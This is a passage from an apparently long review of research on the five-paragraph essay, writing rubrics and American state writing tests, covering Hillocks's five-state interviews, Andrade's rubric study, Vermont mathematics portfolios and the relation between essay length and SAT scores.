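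A more modest defence is that the formula is useful even to pupils who never move beyond it. Tremmel quotes Rosalyn Knutson, who wrote in 1980 that essays written to the form are "not necessarily brilliant" but have virtues that benefit students who will never write professionally. If most adults only need to write clearly now and then, a dependable plan might be enough. But the Harvard education professor Catherine Snow told Sawchuk that most writing outside school takes other forms. Nobody would organise a work memo or a book review as a five-paragraph essay.

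Teachers can give beginners a structure other than the five-paragraph essay. One template from Graff and Birkenstein reads "While they rarely admit as much, ___ often take for granted that ___". To complete it, pupils have to consider what somebody else believes. This is why Graff and Birkenstein defend templates but reject the five-paragraph essay, in which pupils can list three reasons for a thesis without imagining that anyone disagrees.

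Research has done little to settle the dispute. Steve Graham of Arizona State University, who had studied writing instruction for over 30 years, told Sawchuk that little research compares the five-paragraph essay with other ways of teaching writing. Reviews of many studies support more general practices, such as letting pupils work together on drafts and teaching them to combine sentences. To test Smith's and Seo's claim, researchers would need to teach similar classes with and without the form, then follow the pupils for several years and give them tasks that the form does not fit. A comparison after one term would favour the formula, since even its critics agree that it produces quick results.

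### Telling pupils what counts

People usually defend rubrics on grounds of fairness. Teachers traditionally kept their standards to themselves, and only some pupils worked them out. Andrade (2000), in *Using Rubrics to Promote Thinking and Learning*, describes a fifth-grade girl who came home with a terrible report card two weeks after assuring her father that school was going fine. Sobbing, she explained, "I don't know what the grades count on." A pupil whose parent can read a draft and say what a teacher will want may never need a written list of criteria, but other pupils may be able to learn the criteria only at school.

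Heidi Andrade, an education researcher then at Ohio University, calls a rubric "instructional" if pupils can use it while they work. It has to be in language they understand, and it should describe mistakes they actually make. Her rubric for a persuasive essay has eight criteria, each with four levels. Several are familiar, such as organisation and word choice, but one is called "Reasons against the claim":

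- At level 4, the pupil discusses the reasons against the claim and explains why it is valid anyway.
- At level 3, the pupil discusses them but neglects some, or doesn't explain why the claim still stands.
- At level 2, the pupil says that there are reasons against the claim but does not discuss them.
- At level 1, the pupil does not acknowledge them.

Hillocks complained that pupils in Texas could do well by piling up unsupported reasons. Andrade's rubric includes a criterion on opposing arguments because people tend not to consider them unless reminded, and nobody can reach level 4 on it by adding more reasons for the same side. The rubric is therefore good evidence that written criteria can cover more than surface features. It is less demanding about evidence, since supporting reasons must be "clear and accurate" but don't have to be backed up with facts.

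Andrade tested her rubrics in the 1996–97 school year, in nine eighth-grade classes at two Californian schools. *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write* (Andrade, 2001) gives the full results. The 242 pupils wrote three essays about a month apart, each in two drafts. Before the first draft, some classes received a rubric and an explanation of it, which took less than 40 minutes. The other classes wrote the same essays without a rubric. Andrade and three assistants scored the essays on a four-point scale and adjusted the comparison for differences such as earlier grades and test results.

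| Essay | Essays scored | Estimated difference for pupils with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essay | 106 | None |
| Autobiographical journey | 37 | 0.49 points higher |
| Historical fiction or personal challenge | 160 | No clear overall difference; girls 0.31 points lower |

Only the gain on the second essay was statistically significant, and that comparison involved just 26 pupils with the rubric and 11 without. The apparent harm to girls on the third essay fell just short of significance, and teachers reported that pupils had rushed it because of graduation requirements. For the persuasive essay, Andrade calculated that her sample gave only a 31 percent chance of detecting a small effect. She also suspected that three days was too little time for revision.

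The rubrics had a clearer effect on what pupils knew. Some weeks after the last essay, Andrade asked them how teachers decide between an A and a B. At the first school, which was the wealthier one, pupils without the rubrics mentioned spelling, punctuation and neatness, if they named any criteria at all. Among those with the rubrics, 20 mentioned word choice, eight mentioned voice and seven said the writing should be interesting. No one without the rubrics mentioned any of these. At the working-class school the difference was smaller, but the comparison class there was already used to rubrics. So the study supports the claim that pupils learn what counts from a rubric, but it can't show whether pupils with less help at home gain the most.

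Andrade's earlier article, which appears to describe the same study, is more positive about reasoning. It reports that pupils with the rubric tended to consider reasons against their claim, while pupils without it did not. Yet the two groups' persuasive essays received practically identical average scores. Both could be true, because a pupil who gains one level on one of eight criteria raises their average by only an eighth of a point, a difference that could easily go undetected in a sample of this size. But the 2001 paper gives no separate scores for that criterion, so the best evidence that a rubric can improve pupils' reasoning is a general remark without numbers.

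Kohn's objection to rubrics that succeed also applies to Andrade's second essay, the one that showed a gain. To earn the top level for "feelings, insights, lessons learned", a pupil had to draw a general lesson from the journey. Andrade noticed that pupils often tacked the lesson on at the end, as in "I learned a valuable lesson that day". The top level for organisation required at least five paragraphs, even though the assignment was a story about a trip. Three pupils at that school later named five paragraphs as something teachers look for.

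The scorers used nearly the same rubric that the pupils had been given, so a tacked-on lesson could earn points. Half a point on that scale shows that pupils had met more of the criteria. Readers who have not seen the rubric would have to judge whether the stories were better. Andrade saw these clumsy attempts as signs of learning, since pupils were at least trying things they might otherwise have ignored. That is plausible for a first attempt, but it relies on the same hope as teaching the five-paragraph essay, that pupils will later do for good reasons what they first did to meet a requirement.

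Andrade does describe one way to help pupils check their own drafts against a rubric. In later lessons, pupils writing historical fiction underlined "time" and "place" in their rubric, then looked for that information in their drafts to underline it too. They often found nothing to underline, because the details had been so clear in their heads that they assumed they had written them down. The rubric helped them see what a reader would be missing, which is close to what Newkirk wants from a teacher's response. Andrade reports that the exercise seemed to improve many pupils' writing. She also suggests drawing up the criteria with the class after pupils have discussed a strong example and a weak one, although in 2001 she knew of no controlled study of that approach.

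### Blaming the criteria, the prompts and the stakes

Andrade wrote in *Teaching with Rubrics* that whether rubrics are good, bad or "even ugly" depends on how people create and use them. Popham had made a harsher version of this argument in ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997). He called the vast majority of rubrics "instructionally fraudulent" because they are presented as support for teaching but have no effect on it.

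Popham faults some rubrics for using criteria that fit only one task. In one test, pupils looked at a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and identified the materials that had to be invented before such bottles could be widely used. The criteria all concerned that picture, so a teacher could learn nothing from them about the wider skill. Other criteria are so general that pupils learn from them only that a superior answer is superior. Many rubrics are also too long for busy teachers to use. Popham traces the length to state tests, where detailed rules helped scorers agree, and says that textbook publishers then copied the pattern for classrooms.

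Popham's last complaint is about teachers who treat the test as the skill itself. If a mathematics test involves a particular multistep solution, they drill that solution, and their pupils may struggle with a different problem that needs the same ability. Popham calls this aiming for "test mastery rather than skill mastery". Hillocks found the same narrowing of teaching in Texas, but Popham regards it as a mistake by the people using the rubric.

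Jay McTighe's *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics* (2024) reproduces Grant Wiggins's rule that criteria are wrong if a pupil can score highly on every one and still do the task badly. The Texas criteria fail this test, because an essay that contradicted itself about summer holidays got the top score. Wiggins also thought it lazy to describe weak work as merely having less of what strong work has. Florida's levels for support, which run from "inadequate" to "ample", do much the same.

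On this view, we can accept most of the critics' evidence that the scoring guides were poor, the prompts gave pupils nothing to reason about, and teachers drilled what the state rewarded. We need only reject the conclusion that rubrics as such are to blame. Hillocks more or less agrees. He told Manzo (2001), in *Schools Stress Writing for the Test*, that the five-paragraph essay was "organized ignorance", but he praised Kentucky's portfolios. This contrast between states depends on how teachers in each one taught.

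Some faults of rubrics may come from their layout. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common structural design features of rubrics that may represent a threat to validity*, criticise the familiar grid, in which every criterion has the same number of levels. Scorers may be able to distinguish many levels of skill in word choice but only two or three in paragraphing, so a uniform grid can force them to invent distinctions or ignore real ones. Andrade's rubric for persuasive writing has this layout, with four levels for each of its eight criteria.

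Popham's remedy is a rubric of one or two pages with three to five criteria. Each criterion should name an essential part of the skill, apply to many tasks and be teachable. If the designer has to choose between helping teachers and getting scorers to agree, Popham would put helping teachers first.

A state can hardly take that last piece of advice, because it has to compare scores from thousands of classrooms. Popham's examples of teachable criteria for essays are organisation, word choice, mechanics and supporting detail, which are nearly the same things Florida's readers considered. Broad's and Wilson's objection therefore still applies under this reform, since a short list of teachable qualities will tend to leave out the ones that are hard to teach, such as whether an essay is interesting. Popham could reply that a rubric needn't include everything a teacher values. That is reasonable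 as long as the teacher still teaches the rest, but the critics doubt that teachers will.

Working conditions may also help explain why teachers use formulas. Wiley says that formulaic writing is not "the actual villain" and describes teachers with 180 pupils a day, little training in how to teach writing, and a school that faces public embarrassment if scores fall. A method with ready-made lessons and quick marking is a sensible response to those conditions. Graham says teachers rely on the five-paragraph essay partly because they learned it at school and were little prepared to teach anything else. If he is right, many would keep teaching it even if their state dropped its test.

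State officials also argued that a flawed writing test is better than none. In 2001, California replaced its multiple-choice test with one that required pupils in grades 4, 7 and 10 to write. One task gave fourth-graders a passage about frogs and toads and 30 minutes to describe the differences. Robert Anderson, an administrator in the state education department, told Manzo that schools had "to some degree" neglected low-performing pupils, and that the test would make teachers give them at least basic writing instruction. For a pupil who had written almost nothing before, even formulaic teaching might be an improvement.

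Lucy Calkins, who directed a writing project at Teachers College, Columbia University, accepted part of this. She said that before states tested writing, some teachers taught it well but many didn't teach it at all. The tests drew attention to writing, but schools too often responded with test preparation. Sally Hampton of the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching thought the new tests had led many teachers to introduce more kinds of writing, but that pupils in the worst classrooms only drilled the tested kinds. So pupils could have been writing more, as the officials said, even if the writing was narrow, as the critics said. Higher scores would not settle the matter, because scores can rise more than ability does.

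Anderson, Calkins and Stephen Tchudi, a professor of English in Nevada, all told Manzo that schools need not choose, because good, broad teaching leads to high scores anyway. Manzo's own example casts doubt on this. Pupils at Los Penasquitos Elementary School in San Diego wrote letters, persuasive essays, poems, stories and journals, and had usually done well on state tests, but nearly all the normally high-achieving pupils fell short of proficiency on the new writing test. Perhaps the teaching was weaker than it seemed, or the standard was unreasonable in the first year. Either way, the district began collecting lesson plans that resembled the test. Cynthia Marten, a reading specialist at the school, expected that teachers would end up teaching the three tested genres "pretty well", but that the purpose of writing would shift from communication to passing the test.

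## Did state tests change how writing was taught?

Hillocks designed his interviews to compare five states, which he chose because their writing tests differed in format, in procedure and in what pupils, teachers and schools stood to lose. In each state, his team visited two urban districts, two suburban, one rural and one small-town. He first reported a total of more than 350 interviewees. *Research in Writing, Secondary School, 1984-2003* (Hillocks, 2006) gives higher numbers, with over 60 teachers and over 20 administrators or supervisors in every state.

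### Five states and their tests

In 2003 Hillocks published percentages for four of the states, but not Oregon. The percentages cover formulaic teaching of any kind, mainly the five-paragraph theme.

| State | What pupils had to write about | Time | Share describing formulaic teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | A prompt with no information | 40 minutes | 72% |
| Texas | A prompt with no information | Nearly a school day | Nearly 55% |
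| Oregon | A prompt with no information | Three class periods over three days | Not given |
| New York | Supplied texts for three essays, remembered books for a fourth | A single sitting | 5% |
| Kentucky | Topics the pupils chose | A year or more | 6% |

These differences match what pupils had to work with. Teachers seldom talked about formula where the state supplied texts or let pupils find their own material. New York also told scorers to look for evidence in persuasive essays, so it differed from Texas in its criteria as well as its prompts. The differences don't match the stakes, which were low in Illinois but high for schools in Kentucky, and they match the time limit poorly, since Texas pupils had most of a day.

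Oregon would have been the most useful state to know about, because its pupils had plenty of time but no information. A low figure there would suggest that time matters after all. Hillocks apparently favors that view. O'Neill and colleagues quote his book as reporting that persuasive writing "is not so likely to be formulaic" in states that spread the test over more than one session.

The interviews also suggest how the tests influenced teaching. The vast majority of teachers told Hillocks that they taught writing with the model papers from their state's scoring guide. Few had advanced training in writing, and most accepted the state's standard as their own. Some administrators said that teaching a formula was district policy. One elementary school principal said the staff had considered starting in kindergarten, by teaching children to say that they had three reasons for something. A third-grade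 teacher in the same district used "first, next, last" to make sure pupils wrote three body paragraphs, and told Hillocks, "we pound it, pound it, pound it!" Nobody he interviewed in that district talked about teaching pupils how to develop the substance of an argument.

In every state, most teachers who answered thought the test supported a desirable writing programme. In Texas, 61 percent thought so and 24 percent did not. These answers suggest that most of the teachers did not feel the state had forced them to teach badly, but they also fit Hillocks's fear that the test had changed teachers' idea of good writing.

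### What five states can't settle

Reviewers disagreed about how much the study proves. *Testing the Tests*, a favourable review of Hillocks's book, praises his choice of widely differing tests because it let him show how each one shaped a state's idea of good writing. Newfields, who also criticised the missing sample sizes, wrote in Shiken that the book left readers with "nothing but rhetoric and anecdotes".

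That is too harsh, at least once we have the numbers from 2006. With about 60 teachers in a state, chance could easily move a share of 55 percent by a dozen points either way, so the gap between Texas and Illinois may mean little. But the gap between those two states and Kentucky and New York is too wide to dismiss as chance. Teachers in one district do influence each other, and some had to follow a common policy. Even if all the teachers in each district taught the same way, though, the shares would amount to roughly seven formulaic districts out of twelve in Texas and Illinois, and none out of twelve in Kentucky and New York. If the districts were a random sample, chance would produce a split that lopsided less than once in a hundred tries.

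A bigger worry is that Hillocks's team interviewed teachers but did not watch them teach. Teachers interviewed about a state test will naturally talk about how they prepare pupils for it, which meant essays on an unknown prompt in Texas and the portfolio in Kentucky. Some Kentucky teachers may have taught the five-paragraph essay for other purposes and not thought to mention it. Such omissions could exaggerate the contrast between the states, but they could explain all of it only if a great deal of formulaic teaching in Kentucky went unmentioned.

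Writing that doesn't follow a formula isn't necessarily thoughtful either. Newfields reports that Hillocks looked closely at New York's benchmark papers and found that their supposed depth of analysis was often little more than repetition of facts from the supplied texts.

States also differ in ways other than their tests. Kentucky introduced its portfolios as part of a large reform in 1990, and it trained teachers on a scale that few states matched. O'Neill and colleagues list regional writing consultants, summer institutes, grants to schools and televised courses on subjects such as writing in science lessons. Kentucky also supported eight local sites of the National Writing Project, a network that trains teachers of writing. So a Kentucky teacher who avoided teaching formulaic writing might have done so because of the portfolios, the training, or both. Hillocks can't separate these effects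 with only one state of this kind.

His public claim was more limited than his critics sometimes imply. He told Education Week (2001) that teachers teach formulaically "in certain states, because of the assessment". The evidence from his five states isn't enough to establish that the assessment was the cause, but a separate survey provides some further support.

### What teachers assigned under three kinds of test

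In their 2001 survey, O'Neill and colleagues asked high school teachers what writing they assigned, how often, and how long pupils had to write it. In all, 419 teachers in California, 129 in Georgia and 63 in Kentucky answered.

| Teachers who ... | California (multiple choice) | Georgia (timed persuasive essay) | Kentucky (portfolio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| felt that the test strongly influenced their curriculum | 15% | 46% | 76% |
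| assigned more than one persuasive essay a year | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| assigned at least one short story | 63% | 58% | 79% |
| gave pupils three or more days for a piece | 71% | 27% | 54% |
| wanted the piece on the day they assigned it | 8% | 23% | 13% |
| had training in teaching writing in the past year | 72% | 53% | 82% |

Writing instruction in Georgia resembled the state's test. Teachers there assigned more persuasive essays and more papers of about 75 words than teachers elsewhere did, and they expected students to finish sooner. They also seemed to ask for fewer drafts, but that difference could be due to chance.

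Georgia's teachers had the least training, so training is again a rival explanation. Courses in writing usually encourage drafting and revision, so poorly trained teachers might well ask for quick, short pieces whatever their state tested. But limited training doesn't easily explain why Georgia's teachers assigned more persuasive essays in particular, while a state test made up of one persuasive essay does.

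California's test required no writing, yet its teachers allowed more time for writing than Kentucky's did, so unhurried writing doesn't depend on a portfolio. But the writing California teachers assigned was less varied. Asked which kind they assigned most often, 72 percent chose responses to literature, compared with about half in the other two states. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that, with no writing test to imitate, teachers fell back on literature, the usual subject of English lessons.

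Kentucky's teachers felt the influence of their test most strongly, even though Hillocks found almost no formula there. A test can evidently change teaching a great deal without making it formulaic. Kentucky's portfolio had to include a literary piece, and 63 percent of the teachers assigned exactly one short story that year. None assigned four or more, though a few teachers in each of the other two states did. This also looks like teaching to the test, but the test required a wider range of writing.

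None of these figures counts five-paragraph essays, so we have to rely on comments from the 50 Georgia teachers who answered an open question about the test's effects. One wrote that the emphasis on the five-paragraph essay had grown until "practically every other writing form is ignored". Another reported, without complaint, that the school stressed the form in all grades. But some praised the test for making schools teach writing to everyone. One of them said that for years college-bound pupils had written essays while the others answered multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

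Comments like these don't show how common the formula was in Georgia. The sample also has problems, because only schools that sent pupils to a particular public university received the survey, each principal chose the teacher who would answer, and fewer than a third of the schools in Georgia and Kentucky replied. Still, O'Neill and colleagues asked different questions from Hillocks, in mostly different states, and also found that teaching tended to follow the form of the test.

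### Classrooms before the essay tests

Comparing teaching before and after the tests would help more than any number of comparisons between states. The best available starting point is Arthur Applebee's 1981 study of American secondary schools, for which he observed lessons in two Midwestern high schools and sent a questionnaire to a national sample of teachers in several subjects. The results give little reason for nostalgia. Pupils spent about 3 percent of their school time, including homework, on writing a paragraph or more. The first pupil started writing just over three minutes after the teacher introduced a topic. One social science assignment asked for the political, economic, social and cultural changes in Europe at the time of the Reformation, which Applebee considered a subject for whole books. The question made sense only as a check on whether pupils remembered the lesson.

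Hillocks compares these results with interviews he conducted about 20 years later. Nearly all the teachers he interviewed talked about compositions of several paragraphs, even in elementary schools. Applebee found teachers using model pieces of writing in 29 percent of classes, while 78 percent of Hillocks's teachers used models or descriptions of the kind of writing they wanted. Brainstorming rose from 37 to 71 percent, and having pupils respond to each other's work rose from 26 to 66 percent. Hillocks, the tests' best-known critic, concludes that pupils were writing far more than before and credits the state assessments.

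Hillocks may be giving the tests too much credit. Applebee surveyed the whole country, whereas Hillocks interviewed English teachers in five states, and teachers may make their methods sound more diligent than an observer would find them. The National Writing Project had been spreading since 1974, so some of these practices would probably have become more common without the tests. Not every increase was an improvement by Hillocks's own standards, because many of the models that teachers used were the state's benchmark papers, which he thought were poor examples of writing.

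About 59 percent of Applebee's English teachers thought it important for pupils to write more than one draft, and about 60 percent of Hillocks's teachers stressed revision. Hillocks's figure varied widely by state. It was 81 percent in Kentucky and 84 percent in Oregon, but averaged 46 percent in Illinois, New York and Texas, where pupils took the test in one sitting. The time limit seems to affect whether teachers stress revision, even though it did not reliably predict where they used formula. New York was in the group with little revision but had hardly any formula, so teachers can neglect one part of writing without narrowing everything else.

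O'Neill and colleagues also describe a 2003 study by Murphy. When a multiple-choice test replaced an assessment in which pupils wrote, teachers spent less time on writing and more on grammar and usage, and they commented more on grammar when they marked pupils' work. Such a change is better evidence of cause than a difference between two states, because most other conditions stay the same. But the study shows what happens when an essay test is removed, not when one is introduced. The literature has no good count of how many teachers taught the five-paragraph essay before their state introduced an essay test.

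### An older habit

Without that count, defenders of the tests can say that teachers were already using the five-paragraph essay. They are right that it already existed, since Knutson's defence of it and Rose's account of Laurel both date from 1980, when few states tested writing with an essay. Even ASCD, in its attack on the tests, says that they "revitalized the traditional five-paragraph essay", which concedes that the form is older than the tests.

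State tests could have spread the form even though it is older than they are. Tradition alone doesn't explain why formulaic writing was less common in New York than in Illinois. Kentucky's large training programme may have pushed the old habit out of its schools, but it can't explain the difference in New York. The simplest explanation is that teachers everywhere knew the form and some tests gave them a reason to rely on it.

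Other cases show that teachers can find reasons elsewhere. Kahn, in a study from 2000 that Hillocks summarises, examined the quizzes, examinations and assignments that tenth-grade English teachers used in a suburban high school. The National Council of Teachers of English had named the school a Center of Excellence, and its average scores on the state's reading and writing tests tended to be well above the state average, so it can't have been under much pressure to raise them. It taught writing in a single unit of two weeks during the semester, on the five-paragraph theme. Pupils had to place certain sentences in exact positions. The final examination then tested the rules of the form with multiple-choice questions, one of which asked where the thesis statement goes in the last paragraph. (The correct answer was that it always comes first.)

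Over 65 percent of the semester's points came from multiple-choice, matching or true-or-false questions. For the novel *A Separate Peace*, pupils labelled twelve places, objects, characters and situations as symbols of peace or of war, but did not have to explain why any of them was a symbol. The five-paragraph theme suited a department that wanted every answer to be right or wrong. The pressure there seems to have come from how the teachers themselves marked.

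A Chicago school that Anagnostopoulos observed in the late 1990s was in the opposite position. The city had put the school on probation for low scores. It had also introduced its own exam, with a rubric that rewarded pupils for citing details from a book, even irrelevant ones. Teachers guessed at the likely questions. One class, preparing for a question about who the mockingbirds are in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, listed the good things that Boo Radley does, and the teacher congratulated the pupils on getting them all. Sometimes he also explained how to arrange such points in a five-paragraph essay.

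Anagnostopoulos blames the pressure of the examination. Hillocks only partly agrees, because the lessons remind him of the ones Applebee had observed 20 years earlier, when no one was threatening schools with probation. Perhaps the examination preserved a kind of teaching that would otherwise have faded, but someone who observed classes only after the examination was introduced couldn't tell whether it did.

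### How one new teacher came to the form

Johnson, Smagorinsky and two colleagues came closer to separating these influences by following one beginning teacher, whom they call Leigh, in a 2003 case study that Hillocks also summarises. They interviewed and observed her from her student teaching to the end of her first full year, and heard from her again a few years later.

They considered six possible reasons why the five-paragraph theme persists, and set two aside. Leigh was an outstanding candidate who taught the form better than many of her colleagues seemed to, and she helped pupils find ideas and revise, so weak teaching can't explain her choice. She also had good working conditions, so the heavy workload that Wiley described can't explain it either.

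The other four reasons all applied:

- She had years of experience as a pupil watching teachers, and it had left her inclined to favour the form.
- Her university course had not given her a strong basis for criticising it or for teaching in another way.
- The mentors and colleagues from whom she then learned the job concentrated on rigid forms.
- Her school, the community and the state all wanted good results on the writing examination, which encouraged the belief that pupils needed the form.

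If the state had dropped its examination, three of these four pressures would have remained, at least for a while. That fits Graham's view that habit and limited training help to sustain the form. But the four pressures aren't fully separate. Leigh's mentors may have become so attached to rigid forms after years of preparing pupils for examinations, and her own schooling may have included such preparation too. A test could therefore influence a teacher through her colleagues long after anyone thinks of it as the reason. A single case can show that several pressures encouraged formulaic writing, but not how strong each one was.

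A state test can also change how teachers teach when it conflicts with their beliefs. In 2001 Ketter and Poole studied three teachers in a rural Maryland high school, where pupils had to take a state writing test. According to O'Neill and colleagues, these teachers concentrated so hard on getting pupils through it that "they acted against their own beliefs", both in their lessons and in the curriculum guide they wrote. Leigh faced less of a conflict because she was already partly persuaded when she arrived.

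### A rubric with no tradition behind it

It is hard to isolate a rubric's influence on how writing is taught, because teachers were already teaching the five-paragraph essay. The influence is easier to isolate in Vermont mathematics. In the early 1990s the state began to assess pupils with portfolios of their solutions to extended problems, and most teachers had done little of this work before. Stecher and Mitchell (1995), in *Portfolio-Driven Reform*, surveyed 20 fourth-grade teachers and interviewed each by telephone for an hour about the 1993–94 school year.

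Each pupil submitted five to seven of their best pieces from the year. Teachers from other classrooms scored each piece on seven criteria, using four levels for each criterion. Four criteria covered problem solving, such as understanding the problem and choosing an approach. The other three covered how well the pupil communicated the mathematics.

The teachers used the rubric for much more than scoring. Eight of the 20 struggled to say what problem solving was and borrowed words from the rubric to explain it. When teachers listed the skills they taught, the seven they mentioned most often all appeared in the rubric. One teacher said, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." Teachers also looked for problems that would let a pupil earn points on every criterion and turned down otherwise useful ones that would not.

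Some criteria also led pupils to do things that made little mathematical sense. To do well on one, pupils had to extend their solution to a more complicated situation. One teacher objected that nobody who solves a problem then asks how to apply it to other things in life. Another criterion required pupils to identify special factors before they started, which some teachers found contrived. The lessons tacked onto Andrade's travel stories were similar.

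Stecher and Mitchell thought the rubric did some good as well as harm. The teachers said they had learned a great deal from the programme, including that mathematics is more than computation, and all of them now spent more time on problem solving. For a teacher unsure of the subject, seven criteria written by other Vermont teachers were a reasonable place to start. Vermont also collected writing portfolios. Nearly three-quarters of the principals in a related study reported good effects from the programme as a whole, including more writing overall and less dependence on textbooks and worksheets.

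The rubric did not make all the teachers alike, either. They named 20 problem-solving skills, but only three appeared on more than half of the lists. They also disagreed about which skills the same difficult problem required. A rubric can steer teachers towards the same criteria while leaving them a lot of freedom in how to meet them. Twenty teachers' descriptions of their own mathematics lessons are weak evidence about writing. But Vermont had no timed essay and no inherited five-paragraph form, and the state had not yet attached heavy consequences to the scores, although teachers expected that it might. Most of the usual explanations other than the rubric therefore don't apply.

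Stecher and Mitchell thought that teachers relied on the rubric because they did not understand problem solving well enough to plan lessons without it, and they recommended more training. Leigh had turned to her mentors because she lacked the same kind of knowledge about writing. Hillocks argued similarly at the end of *The Testing Trap* that a test can ensure that teachers cover a subject but not that they teach it well.

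## Do formulaic essays score higher, and do higher scores mean better writing?

Teachers who drill the five-paragraph essay usually believe that scorers reward it, sometimes on little evidence. Swain, Graves and Morse (2011), in *A prominent feature analysis of seventh-grade writing*, describe teachers who studied their pupils' returned state essays to find "the rubric underneath the rubric". Some decided that the key was organisation, meaning the five-paragraph theme. Some thought a conclusion should restate the opening sentence. Others noticed that the highest scores seemed to go to papers with a strong voice, which the state's rubrics never mentioned. Swain and colleagues worried that some of these hunches were wrong, and that some might even keep pupils from improving.

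The same belief formed around the SAT, the college admissions test, when it added an essay in March 2005. Randy Bomer, president of the National Council of Teachers of English, told Education Week (2005) that people would come to believe "rightly or wrongly" that a single formula would earn a top score, and would then spend most of their teaching on it. The five-paragraph essay was the obvious candidate for that formula.

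### Five paragraphs on the SAT

In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, a study for the College Board, which owns the SAT, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw (2007) analysed 2,820 SAT essays from the first three sittings. Students had 25 minutes to take a position on a general issue. Two readers each scored the essay out of 6, and the average total was 7.1 out of 12.

| Paragraphs in the essay | Average score (out of 12) | Share of all essays |
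|---|---|---|
| One | 5.6 | 7% |
| Two | 5.9 | 7% |
| Three | 6.7 | 22% |
| Four | 7.5 | 38% |
| Five | 7.7 | 23% |
| Six or more | 7.2 | 3% |

Essays with five paragraphs scored highest, though only slightly higher than those with four. But they didn't necessarily follow the five-paragraph formula that critics object to, and Kobrin and colleagues did not check how many of the 642 did. The College Board later said that just 8 percent of SAT essays followed the formula. If that holds for this sample, where 23 percent of the essays had five paragraphs, about two-thirds of those essays followed some other plan, so their average score is weak evidence about the formula.

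Longer essays also tend to have more paragraphs, and length is much more closely related to the score. The correlation with the score was 0.62 for the number of words and 0.34 for the number of paragraphs, so length can account for about 39 percent (0.62 squared) of the variation in scores. After Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for length, the number of paragraphs accounted for only about 3 percent of the remaining variation. Five-paragraph essays still scored higher than four-paragraph essays, but no longer clearly higher than three-paragraph ones, which would be strange if readers were rewarding the five-paragraph plan itself.

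Adjusting for length may hide part of the formula's effect. A student who has to fill three body paragraphs will probably write more than one who stops after a single reason. If the extra words raise the score, comparing essays of equal length leaves out that benefit. The unadjusted gap of a full point between three and five paragraphs could overstate the benefit, because fluent writers may produce more paragraphs with or without the formula. The true benefit is probably somewhere between the two estimates, and only an experiment that assigned some students to use the formula could measure it.

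There is also a little evidence about the transitions and repeated key words that make connections obvious in a five-paragraph essay. Danielle McNamara, Scott Crossley and Philip McCarthy measured such connections in student essays by computer and found that they were unrelated to readers' ratings. Readers gave higher ratings to essays with features that make a text harder to read, such as more words before the main verb. Other work from the same research group suggests that essays with more paragraphs tend to get better grades. This fits the SAT results, but again doesn't separate the effect of the formula from that of the writer's fluency.

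### A safe score and a top score

The formula may help, as teachers believe, but not necessarily the students they have in mind. Five-paragraph essays averaged 7.7 out of 12, or slightly less than 4 out of 6 from each reader, which is respectable but well below the top score.

Suppose one student would get a 4 out of 12 without a plan and another would get an 11. The formula gives the weaker student something to say in each paragraph and raises their score to 7. It also stops the stronger student from following an interesting idea, and their score drops to 9. The average rises from 7.5 to 8, so the formula would look better in a table like the College Board's, even though the stronger student did worse with it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a teacher can't use an average to decide what to advise a particular pupil.

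This trade is attractive to a school that has to get pupils over a pass mark. Moving a pupil from failing to passing counts, while a strong pupil who drops from an excellent score to a good one still passes. The principal whom Hillocks interviewed about teaching three reasons in kindergarten may have been rational about scores, whatever the lessons did for pupils' writing.

The Florida material is consistent with this. The jump-rope essay earned a 4 out of 6, while a 6 for older pupils required freshness and insight. But Texas gave its top score to a paper that contradicted itself. A state can require very little reasoning for its top score, and a pupil might then earn it by elaborating at length without much thought.

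To find out whether formulaic essays score higher, researchers would need to sort essays by their actual structure and count how many of each kind get the top score. The SAT averages don't show this. In the sample that Swain and colleagues studied, only 28 of 464 pupils got the top score, too few to support firm conclusions about what earns it.

The SAT figures also show how easily a pattern in good essays can become a bad rule. Half of the essays used the first person, but only 22 percent of those with a perfect score did. Kobrin and colleagues warn against concluding from this that pupils should never write "I", because some prompts invite personal stories more than others and the first person may be the best choice for some students. Schaffer's rule of two comments for every detail similarly turned a pattern in good essays into a rule.

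### Length, with and without time to think

Les Perelman, who directed a writing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the SAT essay's best-known critic by arguing that it rewarded length. In 2005 he said that anyone who scored the essays by length, without reading them, would be right over 90 percent of the time. Kobrin and colleagues replied that he had looked at a limited number of essays used to train readers. Training essays are meant to be clear examples of each score, so their scores probably track length more closely than those of ordinary essays. In the larger sample, one essay of 220 words got an 11, and one of 329 words got a perfect 12.

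Still, 39 percent is a lot. Kobrin and colleagues defend it by arguing that a writer needs a certain number of words to develop a point of view. That is surely true of a student who stops after 100 words, but less obviously true of one who pads 300 words to 400, and we can't tell the two cases apart from a correlation. They propose a good test, in which readers score several versions of an essay in the usual way, with the same examples in each version and only the length changed.

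Perelman later looked at how the link between essay length and score changes with the time students have to write. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, he compared College Board research with other studies and with tests he had given at his own university. Length accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20 percent when they had an hour, and 10 percent or less when they had 72 hours. In one set of untimed essays for a psychology course, it accounted for 1.7 percent.

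He concludes that length matters so much on the SAT because students have to write at once about something they may never have considered. He points out that no employer emails a colleague to demand a well-organised response to a proverb within 25 minutes. Hillocks blamed the lack of information more than the time limit.

Perelman's comparison can't separate those two causes, since the students with more time often knew more about the subject too. The psychology essays also had a limit of 1,250 words. When an assignment sets the length, most papers are about the same length, so length can't predict much about their scores. The decline from 25 minutes to 72 hours may therefore exaggerate the effect of time alone. Still, the figures make it likely that a habit of filling the page raises scores most in the kind of test that American states mostly gave.

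### When software scores the essay

It is unclear whether human readers favour five-paragraph essays, but at least one scoring program, the Educational Testing Service's e-rater, had the form built in. E-rater measures features of an essay and combines them into a score. Its developers weighted the features so that the total comes as close as possible to the scores human readers gave a large set of essays. The program relies on stand-ins such as the average length and rarity of the words, rather than analysing the argument.

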